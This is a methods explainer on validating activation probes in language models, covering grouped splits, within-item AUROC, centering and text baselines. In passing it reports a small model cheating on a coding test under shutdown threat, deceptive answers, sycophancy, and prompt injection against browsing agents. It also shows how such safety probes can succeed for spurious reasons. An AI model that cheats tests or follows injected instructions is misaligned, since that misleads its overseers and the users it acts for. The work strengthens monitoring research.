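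A probe for cheating fell much further. An experimenter told the small model Gemma-2-2B that it had failed a coding test seven times and would face shutdown if it failed again, and gave it a way to fake a pass. The 17 conditions combined three ways of cheating with various settings for "steering", which here means adding a vector for an emotion to the model's activations. The model cheated in 0% to 56% of runs, depending on the condition.

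The probe read the last token of the prompt. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 when the folds mixed runs from all conditions, and between 0.49 and 0.52 when the test condition was absent from the training data. Runs of the same condition share a prompt and a steering setting, so the probe could score well in the mixed folds by learning how often the model cheats in each condition.

Sixteen training conditions may be too few for a probe to learn a general sign of cheating. But the same procedure gave AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.80 for labels that describe how the model framed the task, such as whether it hedged, so some signals carried over to new conditions. This comparison is unreliable because two language models that graded the runs agreed poorly on most of the framing labels and only moderately on cheating.

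In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and, in some versions, replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. In all five model set-ups, a probe distinguished intact from corrupted contexts with an AUROC above 0.98. Keeping all versions of a problem in one fold, so that no problem was in both the training and the test data, changed the AUROC by at most 0.003.

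The small change is unsurprising because each of the 500 problems appears both intact and corrupted, so identifying the problem doesn't reveal the label. A harder test was to train on four types of error and evaluate on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and error type, including answers that were off by one. The probe is therefore unlikely to detect only particular kinds of error, although Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits, units and magnitudes still correlate with the label.

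The same probe detects a property of the context very well, but it couldn't predict whether the error would make the model's final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

### Why shuffling labels row by row can miss a leak

Another common control is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and check that its score drops to 0.5. Whether this can reveal a leak depends on what the researcher shuffles.

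Suppose the model flatters the user in all ten answers to each of 50 questions and in none of the answers to the other 50. Shuffling the labels row by row gives the ten answers to each question a random mix of labels, so the labels on a question's training rows no longer predict the labels on its test rows. A probe trained on the shuffled labels therefore scores about 0.5, even if the original probe only recognised questions.

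When labels are shuffled by item, as in the coin-toss test, all ten answers to a question get the same new label. A row-level split can put some of those answers in the training data and others in the test data, so a score above 0.5 shows that the probe recognises questions.

*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) applied the item-level shuffle to phone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease. For voice recordings from 22 people, the scores with shuffled diagnoses centred on an AUROC of 0.95. The score with the real diagnoses was in the middle of these, so the classifier had learned to recognise people and had learned little or nothing about the disease.

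For a finger-tapping task, also with 22 people, the real score was in the upper tail of the shuffled scores, so the classifier had also learned something about the disease. The shuffled scores tended to fall as the number of people grew to 240 for voice and 290 for tapping, because individuals became harder to identify.

When Zhang and colleagues shuffled their labels sample by sample, their detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.53 in every setting, and they concluded that the detectors had not memorised samples. But each attack template occurs in many samples, always with the label "attack". The shuffle breaks that link, so even a detector that recognised templates would have scored about 0.5. Their results on new attack templates are much better evidence against memorisation. An item-level control would swap labels between whole templates and benign questions, then test on templates seen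 in training.

The item-level shuffle works only when each item has a single label, so it can't be used on pairs like Kirin's, in which one reply is positive and the other negative. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest restricted shuffles for such cases but leave them to future work. Noël uses one to test a direction computed from 204 questions, each with two opposite answers. He swaps the two labels within randomly chosen questions, which keeps the pairs intact but removes the consistent difference between the labels.

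### What new items share with old ones

Grouping by item doesn't remove a property that training and test items share. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, using the test set where format separates "testing" from "deployment". Its AUROC was 0.994 with ordinary folds and 0.993 when repeats of a prompt were kept in the same fold. Only 5 of the 400 items were repeats, so grouping had almost no leakage to remove, and the held-out items still differed in format.

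Items from one data set can also share patterns that are harder to spot. Mishra and colleagues tested their probes on questions from two other medical exam collections. The average AUROC was 0.12 lower on one and 0.21 lower on the other than on held-out questions from the original collection. The format of the questions didn't explain the drop, and the researchers suggest that the probes partly depend on the structure of the data set.

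*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* treats leaks and confounds as separate problems that need separate cleaning. In its homepage data, balancing the topics removed a topic confound but not the leakage between rows from the same snapshot. In its caption data, the two classes came from different sources, which left traces such as typography in the text. A probe's AUROC on those captions fell from 0.996 to 0.730 once both classes had the same presentation.

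## What is left when answers to the same item are compared?

A grouped split guarantees that the test questions are new, but they can still share a topic or a format with the training questions. Two answers to the same question share that question's topic and format, so if a probe scores the sycophantic answer to question 17 above the candid one, the question can't be the reason for the difference.

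Researchers can score a probe by comparing answers only with other answers to the same item, which gives the within-item AUROC. They can also train the probe on differences within items by subtracting each item's average activation from its rows, which is called within-item centering.

### Scoring a probe inside each item

To compute the within-item AUROC, take the AUROC of each question i separately, using only that question's answers, and average over the questions that have both kinds of answer:

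within-item AUROC = Σᵢ aᵢ AUROCᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

The weight aᵢ is 1 if every question should count equally, and nᵢ⁺nᵢ⁻ if every pair of answers should count equally. Here nᵢ⁺ is the number of sycophantic answers to question i, and nᵢ⁻ is the number of other answers.

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) computed both pooled and within-item AUROC for the same probe. A reasoning model attempted each of 128 maths problems 256 times, and the probe read the first four tokens of an attempt to predict whether its final answer would be right. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the 0.84 that Joey David had published for a similar probe. On the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect attempts, the within-item AUROC was 0.496 with problems weighted by their failed attempts and 0.515 with problems weighted by pairs. Neither differs detectably from guessing, and the same was true at nine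 later points, up to token 512.

The within-item AUROC is misleading if an answer's score uses the labels of the item's other answers. Suppose nine of a question's ten answers are sycophantic, and each answer is scored by the share of sycophantic answers among the other nine. Each sycophantic answer gets 8/9 and the remaining one gets 9/9, so every pair is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0. Bulut notes that this result is purely arithmetic, and that a score with no information about the individual attempt still gives an AUROC of 0.5.

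### Subtracting the item's average

To center the activations, average the nᵢ activations of an item and subtract the result x̄ᵢ from each of them. In the additive model from earlier, this removes the overall mean m and the item effect uᵢ, because they are the same in every row of the item:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ = (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ) d + (eᵢⱼ − ēᵢ)

Here ȳᵢ and ēᵢ are the item's average label and average noise. The remainder is the behaviour effect d, multiplied by the difference between the answer's label and the item's average label, plus noise.

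Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one that depends on the topic and one that depends on flattery. Four answers are about a poem and four are about an arithmetic problem. Flattery raises the second number by 2, and there is no noise.

| Answers | Label | Activation | Centered activation | Centered label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, three answers | ½ (sycophantic) | (10, 3) | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
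| Poem, one answer | −½ (other) | (10, 1) | (0, −1.5) | −0.75 |
| Arithmetic, one answer | ½ (sycophantic) | (2, 3) | (0, 1.5) | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic, three answers | −½ (other) | (2, 1) | (0, −0.5) | −0.25 |

The poem's average activation is (10, 2.5) and the arithmetic problem's is (2, 1.5). Without centering, the sycophantic answers average (8, 3) and the others (4, 1), so the difference-of-means probe is w = (4, 2) and puts most of its weight on the topic. With centering, the averages are (0, 0.75) and (0, −0.75), so w = (0, 1.5), which puts no weight on the topic.

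That result has the right direction but is too short, since the true effect is 2. This happens because the labels are unevenly divided within each item. When most answers to a question are sycophantic, they dominate the average, so subtracting the average removes most of the effect from them. In the running example, where each question's answers split nine to one, only 0.36 d would remain.

Centering the labels as well corrects the length:

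estimate of d = Σ y′ᵢⱼ x′ᵢⱼ / Σ (y′ᵢⱼ)²

In the small example this is (0, 3) / 1.5 = (0, 2). The length doesn't affect how a probe ranks answers, but it matters for measuring how large the effect is.

Logistic regression needs yes-or-no labels, so it can't use centered ones. With the original labels, it would have to separate a typical sycophantic answer about a poem, at 0.1 d, from a typical candid answer about arithmetic, at −0.1 d, and noise could easily hide the difference. A researcher can avoid this by keeping equal numbers of each kind of answer per question, or by training on differences between two answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* trains on differences to rank candidate answers A and B. Its score is w · (h_A − h_B), where h is an answer's activation vector, and the subtraction cancels the question's effect.

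### How centering relates to fixed effects

Statisticians call this subtraction the within transformation. It is a shortcut for fitting a fixed-effects regression, which gives every item its own constant. With ordinary least squares, centering the activations and labels within each of 100 questions gives the same weights as adding 100 constants to the regression. A random-effects model treats the constants as draws from a common distribution and, in its standard form, assumes they are unrelated to the explanatory variables, which here are the activations. Probe data violate that assumption whenever the activations reveal a topic that is correlated with the behaviour.

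Fixed effects don't solve the problem Clark called the "fixed-effect fallacy", which was that psychologists tested a handful of words and generalised to new ones. The 1,000 centered answers still come from 100 questions, so confidence intervals should be computed by resampling questions.

Real activations can depend on the question more than on the outcome. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled an activation successful if the model then answered correctly, and unsuccessful otherwise. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average successful and average unsuccessful activations for the same question had a cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the average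 successful activations for two different questions of the same task.

The item can also be a position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas were concerned that a probe could do well by detecting position, because activations early in the reasoning succeed more often. They shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate, and retrained the probe. The average AUROC for Llama fell from 0.84 to 0.55, so position explains little of the original score.

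### Centering in training and in testing

For a linear probe, centering the test data doesn't change the within-item AUROC:

w · (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ) = w · xᵢⱼ − w · x̄ᵢ

The last term is the same for every answer to question i, so it shifts all their scores equally and doesn't change their order. A researcher can therefore compute the within-item AUROC from the original scores. This doesn't hold for a neural network that receives the centered vectors as input.

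Centering the training data matters because it changes w. In the small example, the uncentered probe (4, 2) gives the sycophantic answer about the poem a score of 46 and the other answer 42, so it ranks them correctly. But if the topic number varied by 1 between answers for an unrelated reason, the score would move by 4, enough to erase the gap. The centered probe gives the topic number no weight, so it would still rank the answers correctly.

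An ordinary probe can score a within-item AUROC of 0.5 even when the activations contain a signal about the individual attempt, because it may have learned to tell items apart instead. To check for this, Bulut trained a new probe on centered activations and tested it on problems it hadn't seen. It scored 0.490 at token 4, 0.556 at token 32, and between 0.52 and 0.54 at later tokens. The activations therefore contain some information about the individual attempt, but far less than a pooled AUROC of 0.849 would suggest.

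When probes were fitted to single problems, most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 at token 4. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, and Bulut thinks the model was answering without reasoning. A centered probe trained on many problems uses one direction for all of them, so it can miss signals that occur in only a few.

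### Where the method stops working

Within-item comparison needs items with both outcomes. If the model produces the behaviour at rate p on a question, the chance that n answers include both outcomes is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model shows its more common behaviour on an item with probability p, the chance that ten answers include both behaviours is 65% for p = 0.9 but under 10% for p = 0.99. At p = 0.99, it takes 100 answers to raise that chance to 63%, and when both behaviours do appear, the rarer one most likely appears only once or twice. For refusal, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) started from 7,664 prompts and found between 9 and 144 per model that drew both refusals and compliance. The result also applies only to questions on which the model's behaviour varies, and a probe might behave differently on the rest.

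Centering doesn't replace the grouped split. If an item has two rows, their average lies halfway between them, so the centered rows are

x′₁ = ½ (x₁ − x₂) and x′₂ = −½ (x₁ − x₂)

These two rows are negatives of each other and have opposite labels, so putting one in the training data and the other in the test data causes the same leak as in Kirin's preference study. With more rows per item, the leak is weaker but still present, because an item's centered rows always add up to zero.

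A monitor on a live system gets only one answer to each new prompt, so it has no item average to subtract. It can apply a probe trained on centered data to the raw activation, but the score then includes w · uᵢ, which differs between prompts. An alarm threshold that suits one prompt may therefore not suit another. The developer could estimate the average by sampling more answers to the same prompt, but would then have to generate many answers to check one.

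Centering also leaves the effect of an instruction in place, as the earlier algebra showed. For example, the default training pair in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* has one prompt that tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and another that tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The response to both is the same sentence about the blue whale. Centering removes everything the two rows share, so only the effect of the instruction is left. We can't tell from the centered data whether the model represents deception or only the word "deceptive".

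### Probes that read only the prompt

Developers would like a probe to warn them before the model has written anything. Such a probe usually reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, so its within-item AUROC is always 0.5. If nine of ten answers to one prompt are flattering, the tenth differs because of random token sampling, which happens after the probe has read the activation.

A prompt-reading probe can therefore predict only how likely an item is to produce the behaviour. The natural test is to compare its score for each prompt with the share of answers to that prompt that show the behaviour. A high score doesn't show that the model will give a flattering answer, because the same activation also precedes candid answers to the same prompt.

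*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested probes at several reading positions to predict whether a model would produce a particular marker. The best position was just before the model began to reason, where the strongest probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so this score measures how well the probe ranks prompts. On two of the benchmarks, scores fell close to chance deeper in the reasoning.

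Bulut saw a similar decline in the pooled AUROC, from 0.849 at token 4 to about 0.55 from token 32 onwards, and attributes it to information about the problem fading as the model writes. So a probe that does best at the start of an answer may be detecting leftover information about the prompt.

### The looped-model study

Kirin's study of correctness tests how much a probe can gain from the first tokens of an answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a further-trained version of the looped model from the preference study. In each logic puzzle, it used a few facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per puzzle and averaged the activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. The probe predicted whether the eventual conclusion would be right.

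On the first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. The model makes more mistakes on harder puzzles, so Kirin generated 1,164 new puzzles and gave the baseline six facts about each, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline then reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

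Comparing answers to the same puzzle keeps the difficulty constant. Of 73 held-out pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe's score therefore contains some information about the individual answer.

That information could come from the visible text alone. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and short letter sequences in the same text picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. On all 237 pairs in the second set, it scored 76% and the probe scored 71%. A fine-tuned language model that read the text also did about as well as the probe.

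Kirin then looked at when each answer stated its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion first. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs and in 52% of the others. It seems to detect that an answer will reach its conclusion early, which on these puzzles usually means the answer will be wrong. This analysis wasn't planned, but its result is consistent with a model that sometimes concludes too early. It also shows that comparing answers to the same item can leave a confound in place, because the timing differs between answers to the same puzzle.

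In a further test on the first set of puzzles, Kirin trained a probe to predict which option the model would choose, but the probe learned to predict the puzzle's solution instead. When applied to 155 answers that turned out wrong, it predicted the correct option for 70% of them and the option the model actually chose for 17%. For pairs of answers to the same puzzle that ended in different options, its predictions tracked the individual answer 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

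The within-item result may not extend beyond these puzzles and this version of the model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the probe picked the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs. When a sister model solved the original puzzles, the probe picked the right answer in 57% of 102 pairs. Both intervals include chance (50%), but they also include moderate effects, because the models were seldom wrong and few questions had both right and wrong answers.

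### Confidence in factual answers

The stated-confidence study, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, has many more usable questions. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two reasoning models 1,000 questions from each of four factual question collections and sampled ten answers to each question. Their probe reads the last token before the answer, after the model has finished reasoning, so its score can differ between answers to the same question. They trained it on other questions from TriviaQA, one of the four collections.

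The table shows results for the larger model, Qwen3-14B. Answer frequency is a simple baseline that scores an answer by how often it occurs among the ten samples.

| Collection | Questions with both outcomes | Pooled AUROC, probe | Within-item AUROC, probe | Within-item AUROC, answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
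| NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| SimpleQA | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |

Over all four collections, the probe's within-item AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Answer frequency scored 0.637 and 0.669, respectively. Unlike the probe Bulut tested, this one distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question, but counting answers works about as well. When Xi and colleagues used the probe to choose the best of several answers, the result was close to that of a majority vote.

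They conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. They then fine-tuned models to state the probe's score as their confidence, using either each answer's own score or the average score across all answers to the question. The averages worked better. On the three collections that weren't used for training, the calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen and from 0.140 to 0.089 for Ministral. Using the average is the reverse of centering, which removes the item's average and keeps the differences between answers. Information about the item is therefore useful for estimating confidence, even though it does little to identify the right answer.

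The same pattern appears without a probe. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) scored reasoning by how certain the model was of each token. One score ranked the correct response above the incorrect one in 58.3% of pairs from the same question and 80.1% of pairs from different questions, and its pooled AUROC was 0.799. The percentage was higher for different-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, data set and score.

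### When comparing within items reveals a signal

The probes tested by Bulut and by Xi and colleagues scored lower within items than across them, but within-item comparison can also uncover information that an ordinary probe misses. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) made ten copies of each of 137 maths word problems, varying only the last digit of one number. A probe predicted that digit from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

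An ordinary probe, tested on new kinds of problem, was right 12% to 27% of the time across four language models. After Shalev Merin centered the activations by subtracting each family's average, the same kind of probe averaged between 79% and 88% in three of the models and scored 92% to 97% in the fourth. Even with more training data, about 45,000 questions, the best ordinary probe reached 52%, while the centered one scored 86% in the same model.

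The prompts in a family differ, so their last-token activations differ too, and the limit on prompt-reading probes doesn't apply. The digit was hard to read because it changes the activation much less than the rest of the problem does. On bare additions, where the prompts differ only in their numbers, an ordinary probe was right at least 96% of the time.

The centered probe needs all ten versions of a problem, so Shalev Merin uses it to test whether the digit is present, not to read a new prompt. Even a clear positive result doesn't mean the model uses the information. Centered probes could also read a number in an irrelevant sentence and a colour word. In a separate test, the model had to name the capital of the country a given city is in. From layer 12 onwards, the country could be read at the last token of the prompt with at least 92% accuracy, but replacing the entire activation there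 had no effect on the answer.

### The missing tests for deception, sycophancy and refusal

These within-item results concern whether answers are correct and whether activations contain a copied value. They don't show whether probes for deception, sycophancy or refusal read more than the prompt. A brief literature search found no within-item AUROC for any of these three kinds of probe, but such results may exist.

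Some existing designs come close to comparing answers to the same item. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) presents each item with two opposing user opinions and samples ten answers for each opinion, to test whether adding a vector to the activations changes the model's agreement. A probe study could compare the ten answers to the same item and opinion, if some agree and some don't. Comparing answers across the two opinions would be weaker, because the wording of the prompt changes with the opinion.

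*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) generated five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and five final outputs from each chain. One of its data sets keeps only prompts for which at least 80% of the outputs agree, which discards many of the prompts that a within-item test needs. Another keeps individual chains whose five outputs all refuse or all comply, so two chains for the same prompt can have opposite labels. A probe applied to the reasoning could be scored on those pairs.

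Deception is harder to test this way because the comparison needs honest and deceptive answers to exactly the same prompt, including the instruction. The evaluation data in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* are responses sampled at random from the model in scenarios that involve deception. Sampling each scenario many times and keeping the scenarios that produce both honest and deceptive answers would provide the pairs.

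## Which baseline classifiers should a probe have to beat?

Comparing answers to the same item works only when the model behaves both ways on that item, but baseline classifiers don't have this restriction. A baseline learns from the same labels as the probe, but its only input is the information that a rival explanation uses to account for the probe's score. If a classifier given only the length of each answer predicts sycophancy as well as the probe does, the probe's score isn't evidence that the activations contain anything beyond length.

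The table lists the usual baselines from weakest to strongest. The order is approximate, because a classifier that uses only a few numbers can beat every other method if those numbers reflect how the researcher built the data.

| Baseline | What it receives | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | How common each label is | One label is simply more common |
| Length and metadata | A few numbers, such as prompt length | Length, position or the construction of the data reveals the label |
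| Word counts | How often each word occurs | Particular words reveal the label |
| Sentence embeddings | A vector from a separate text encoder | The general meaning of the text reveals the label |
| Language model reading the text | The whole text | A competent reader could tell, or the model's own output already shows it |
| Probe on another model | Activations of a model that didn't produce the behaviour | Any capable model represents this property of the prompt |

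### Majority class, length and metadata

The majority-class baseline always predicts the more common label. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), a small model's first attempt failed on 266 of 444 programming tasks. Always predicting failure would therefore be right 60% of the time. A constant prediction has an AUROC of only 0.5, so this baseline matters mainly for studies that report accuracy.

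A stricter baseline also receives each question's category. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the share of correct answers ranged from 20% to 62% across three categories, so the category alone predicts a good deal about whether an answer is correct. The probe was 2.4 points more accurate than the strongest baseline, which is less than the variation between folds.

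Di Cicco's probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone scored 0.657. To find out how much of the probe's score came from length, Di Cicco removed length from the activations:

1. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation, fit a straight line that predicts it from prompt length, using only the training tasks.
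2. Subtract the line's prediction from that number in both the training and the test tasks.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.

The new probe scored 0.842, so length explains little of the original result. Three nonlinear models given only the length scored at most 0.657, so a more complicated relationship with length is unlikely to explain the rest.

But length is a weak baseline. The tasks also come in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco tested no baseline that used the tier or the words of the task. Because the probe reads only the prompt, it may be detecting the task's difficulty, which a human programmer could also judge from the description.

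A metadata baseline can beat a probe. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied indirect prompt injection against web-browsing agents, where an attacker places instructions in a page and hopes that the agent follows them. They replayed 80 recorded browsing tasks through a model that reads text and screenshots, inserting an attack at one step of each task. They trained a separate probe for each place where the attack could appear.

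| Location of the attack | Probe AUROC | AUROC from four numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 0.705 | 1.000 |
| Output of a tool | 0.771 | 1.000 |
| Banner on the screenshot | 0.998 | 0.614 |

The four numbers are the step's position, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and the difference between that length and the prompt's length at the same step without an attack. The last number is zero for every clean step and positive whenever the attack adds text, so it separates clean steps from attacked ones perfectly. A live monitor couldn't use it, because it would have no clean copy for comparison. The perfect score shows that the data can't test whether a probe detects malicious content, since any added text would be enough to identify the attacked steps.

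The probes for text attacks also failed a more direct test. When Li and colleagues replaced the attack with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probes tended to score that text higher than the attack, with AUROCs of about 0.36.

Metadata doesn't explain the 0.998, because a banner on a screenshot adds almost nothing to the prompt's length. Li and colleagues therefore kept the probe and changed the banner's content, but not its position, size, font or colour.

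| Banner | AUROC, this banner against clean steps | AUROC, attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separates gibberish from clean steps as well as it separates an attack from them, and it can't reliably tell the two banners apart. It seems to detect mostly that a banner with text is present. There were only 20 test tasks, so the interval around 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647, and a moderate difference is still possible. The attack tended to score above the harmless instructions, so the probe may use some of the text's meaning, but the researchers had only five such instructions.

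### Word counts

The most common text baseline is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It turns a text into a list with one number for each word in the vocabulary:

number for a word = (times it occurs in this text) × log(N / n)

N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. In the running example, "the" might occur in all 1,000 answers, so its logarithm is log 1 = 0 and the word has no effect. A word that occurs in ten answers gets log 100, or about 4.6. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word, as a linear probe learns one weight per activation number.

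TF-IDF ignores word order unless the researcher also counts pairs or longer sequences of words, yet it often does as well as a probe. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent's commands changed which files were locked, and a probe had to recover the current state of each lock. The probe's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for TF-IDF on the same text. The interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 3.7 percentage points. A program that replayed the commands recovered the state of every lock, so neither classifier came close to using all the information in the text.

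Word-count classifiers do much better on some labels than on others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking, where slurs and stock attack phrases are common. On sentiment, an activation classifier scored 0.97, 13 points above TF-IDF. Sycophantic answers also have a distinctive vocabulary, and TF-IDF scored between 0.84 and 0.97 on sycophancy in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026).

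A researcher can also choose examples on which single-word counts are useless. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a candidate conclusion followed from some premises. They made 73 of the false conclusions by rearranging the words of the true one, for example by swapping "the module" and "the application", with small grammatical changes in three cases. Rearranging words leaves their counts unchanged, but a probe still separated these false conclusions from true ones with an AUROC of 0.897.

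### Sentence embeddings

A text encoder is a neural network that turns a passage into one vector, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Training a logistic regression on these embeddings tests whether the general meaning of the text is enough to predict the label.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, compared word-count and embedding classifiers with probes on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each classifier had to predict whether a user's request needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, such as by making a booking. A prediction counted as correct only if all three answers were right.

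The researchers also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model must look up live inventory, but the request already gives the number.

| Classifier | Main test | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5% to 94.8% | 58.2% to 62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
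| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

Misleading wording increased the probes' lead over the best text baseline from 6–9 points to 19–24 points. The probes therefore use information that these baselines miss, although the probes' accuracy also fell by at least 30 points.

This lead shows that the models' layers extract more of a request's meaning than the encoder does, and a better encoder might do as well. The lead isn't evidence of an intention or a decision, because the label describes the request, not anything the model did.

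Researchers can also test how much the model's own processing adds. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a probe on the average input embedding, the mean of the vectors the model looks up for each token before its first layer. If that probe does as well as one on a later layer, the layers in between have added nothing that helps a linear probe.

### A language model reading the text

A language model can predict the label directly from the text, using word order, context and general knowledge. If this is the model being probed, the baseline also tests whether the information is already available in its output.

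Probes often appear to be much more accurate than the model's own answers. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), probes on five models distinguished secure from insecure code with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.77, while the same models scored between 0.49 and 0.52 when asked for a yes-or-no answer. The models that Choo and colleagues tested classified only 54% to 69% of the main test requests correctly when asked in words.

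A yes-or-no answer can be a poor measure of what is in the output, though. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the logic experiment, answered YES to all 1,200 questions, half of which had a false conclusion. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, while a probe reached an AUROC of 0.964. But before a model chooses a token, it gives every possible token a numerical score, and Villuri and colleagues subtracted one score from the other:

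margin = score for YES − score for NO

The model answers YES whenever the margin is positive, and here it was always positive. The margin was still larger for true conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Counting an answer as YES only above a higher threshold, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the margin scored 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the output contained nearly everything that the probe found.

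The near-chance answers about code security could have a similar cause. Comparing the probe's AUROC with that of the YES–NO margin would show how much of the gap comes from a badly placed threshold.

A probe's lead also depends on which output the researcher compares it with. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 multiple-choice questions. They picked the answer whose activation lay furthest along that direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this method was 10 to 32 percentage points more accurate than picking the answer to whose words the model assigned the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the lead was 38 to 52 points.

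Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the activations contain more information about correctness than the model uses in its output. But their baseline scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. A model that saw all the options and answered with a letter might do better. On TruthfulQA the baseline was also easy to beat, because it was right only 29% to 40% of the time. The researchers say this is because it gives confident answers higher scores, and those are often wrong on that test. A classifier given only the answers would show whether their wording is enough to identify the false ones.

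### A probe on another model

A text classifier may miss something in a prompt that any capable language model would represent. To test this, a researcher can train a probe on a second model's activations, using the first model's labels. The second model has read the same prompts but hasn't made the first model's decisions.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise, to Llama-3.3-70B. The model asked a clarifying question in 42 cases. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which requests would draw a question with a balanced accuracy of 0.866 at its best layer. The same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which had produced none of the responses, reached 0.72. Jalal-Kamali's explanation is that ambiguous requests tend to draw clarifying questions, and a small model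 can represent ambiguity too.

The remaining 14 points are harder to interpret. With 100 requests, each score has a standard error of three to five points. The larger model may also just extract more detail from the requests, as Jalal-Kamali acknowledges. A fairer comparison would use a model about as capable as the 70B model but which rarely asks clarifying questions.

Jalal-Kamali also changed the activations directly, which provides a kind of evidence that baseline classifiers cannot. Adding a vector for clarifying questions raised the rate of such questions from 40% to 86% on 50 test requests, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. Removing the direction at every layer cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 on one half of the requests and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

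So the model does use this direction when responding. But the direction could still represent how ambiguous the request is, because a model that treats a request as more ambiguous would also ask more questions.

### How to measure the probe's lead

The probe and the baseline should train and test on the same items, so that neither gets an easier split. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), for example, uses the same eight folds for its probes and its text classifiers. The researcher can then calculate an interval for the difference between the two scores:

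1. Score every test answer with both classifiers.
2. Draw items at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test set, and keep all the answers to each item drawn.
3. Compute both AUROCs on this sample and subtract the baseline's from the probe's.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and discard the 25 lowest and 25 highest differences. The rest span a 95% interval.

The interval doesn't include the uncertainty from training, because both classifiers stay the same throughout.

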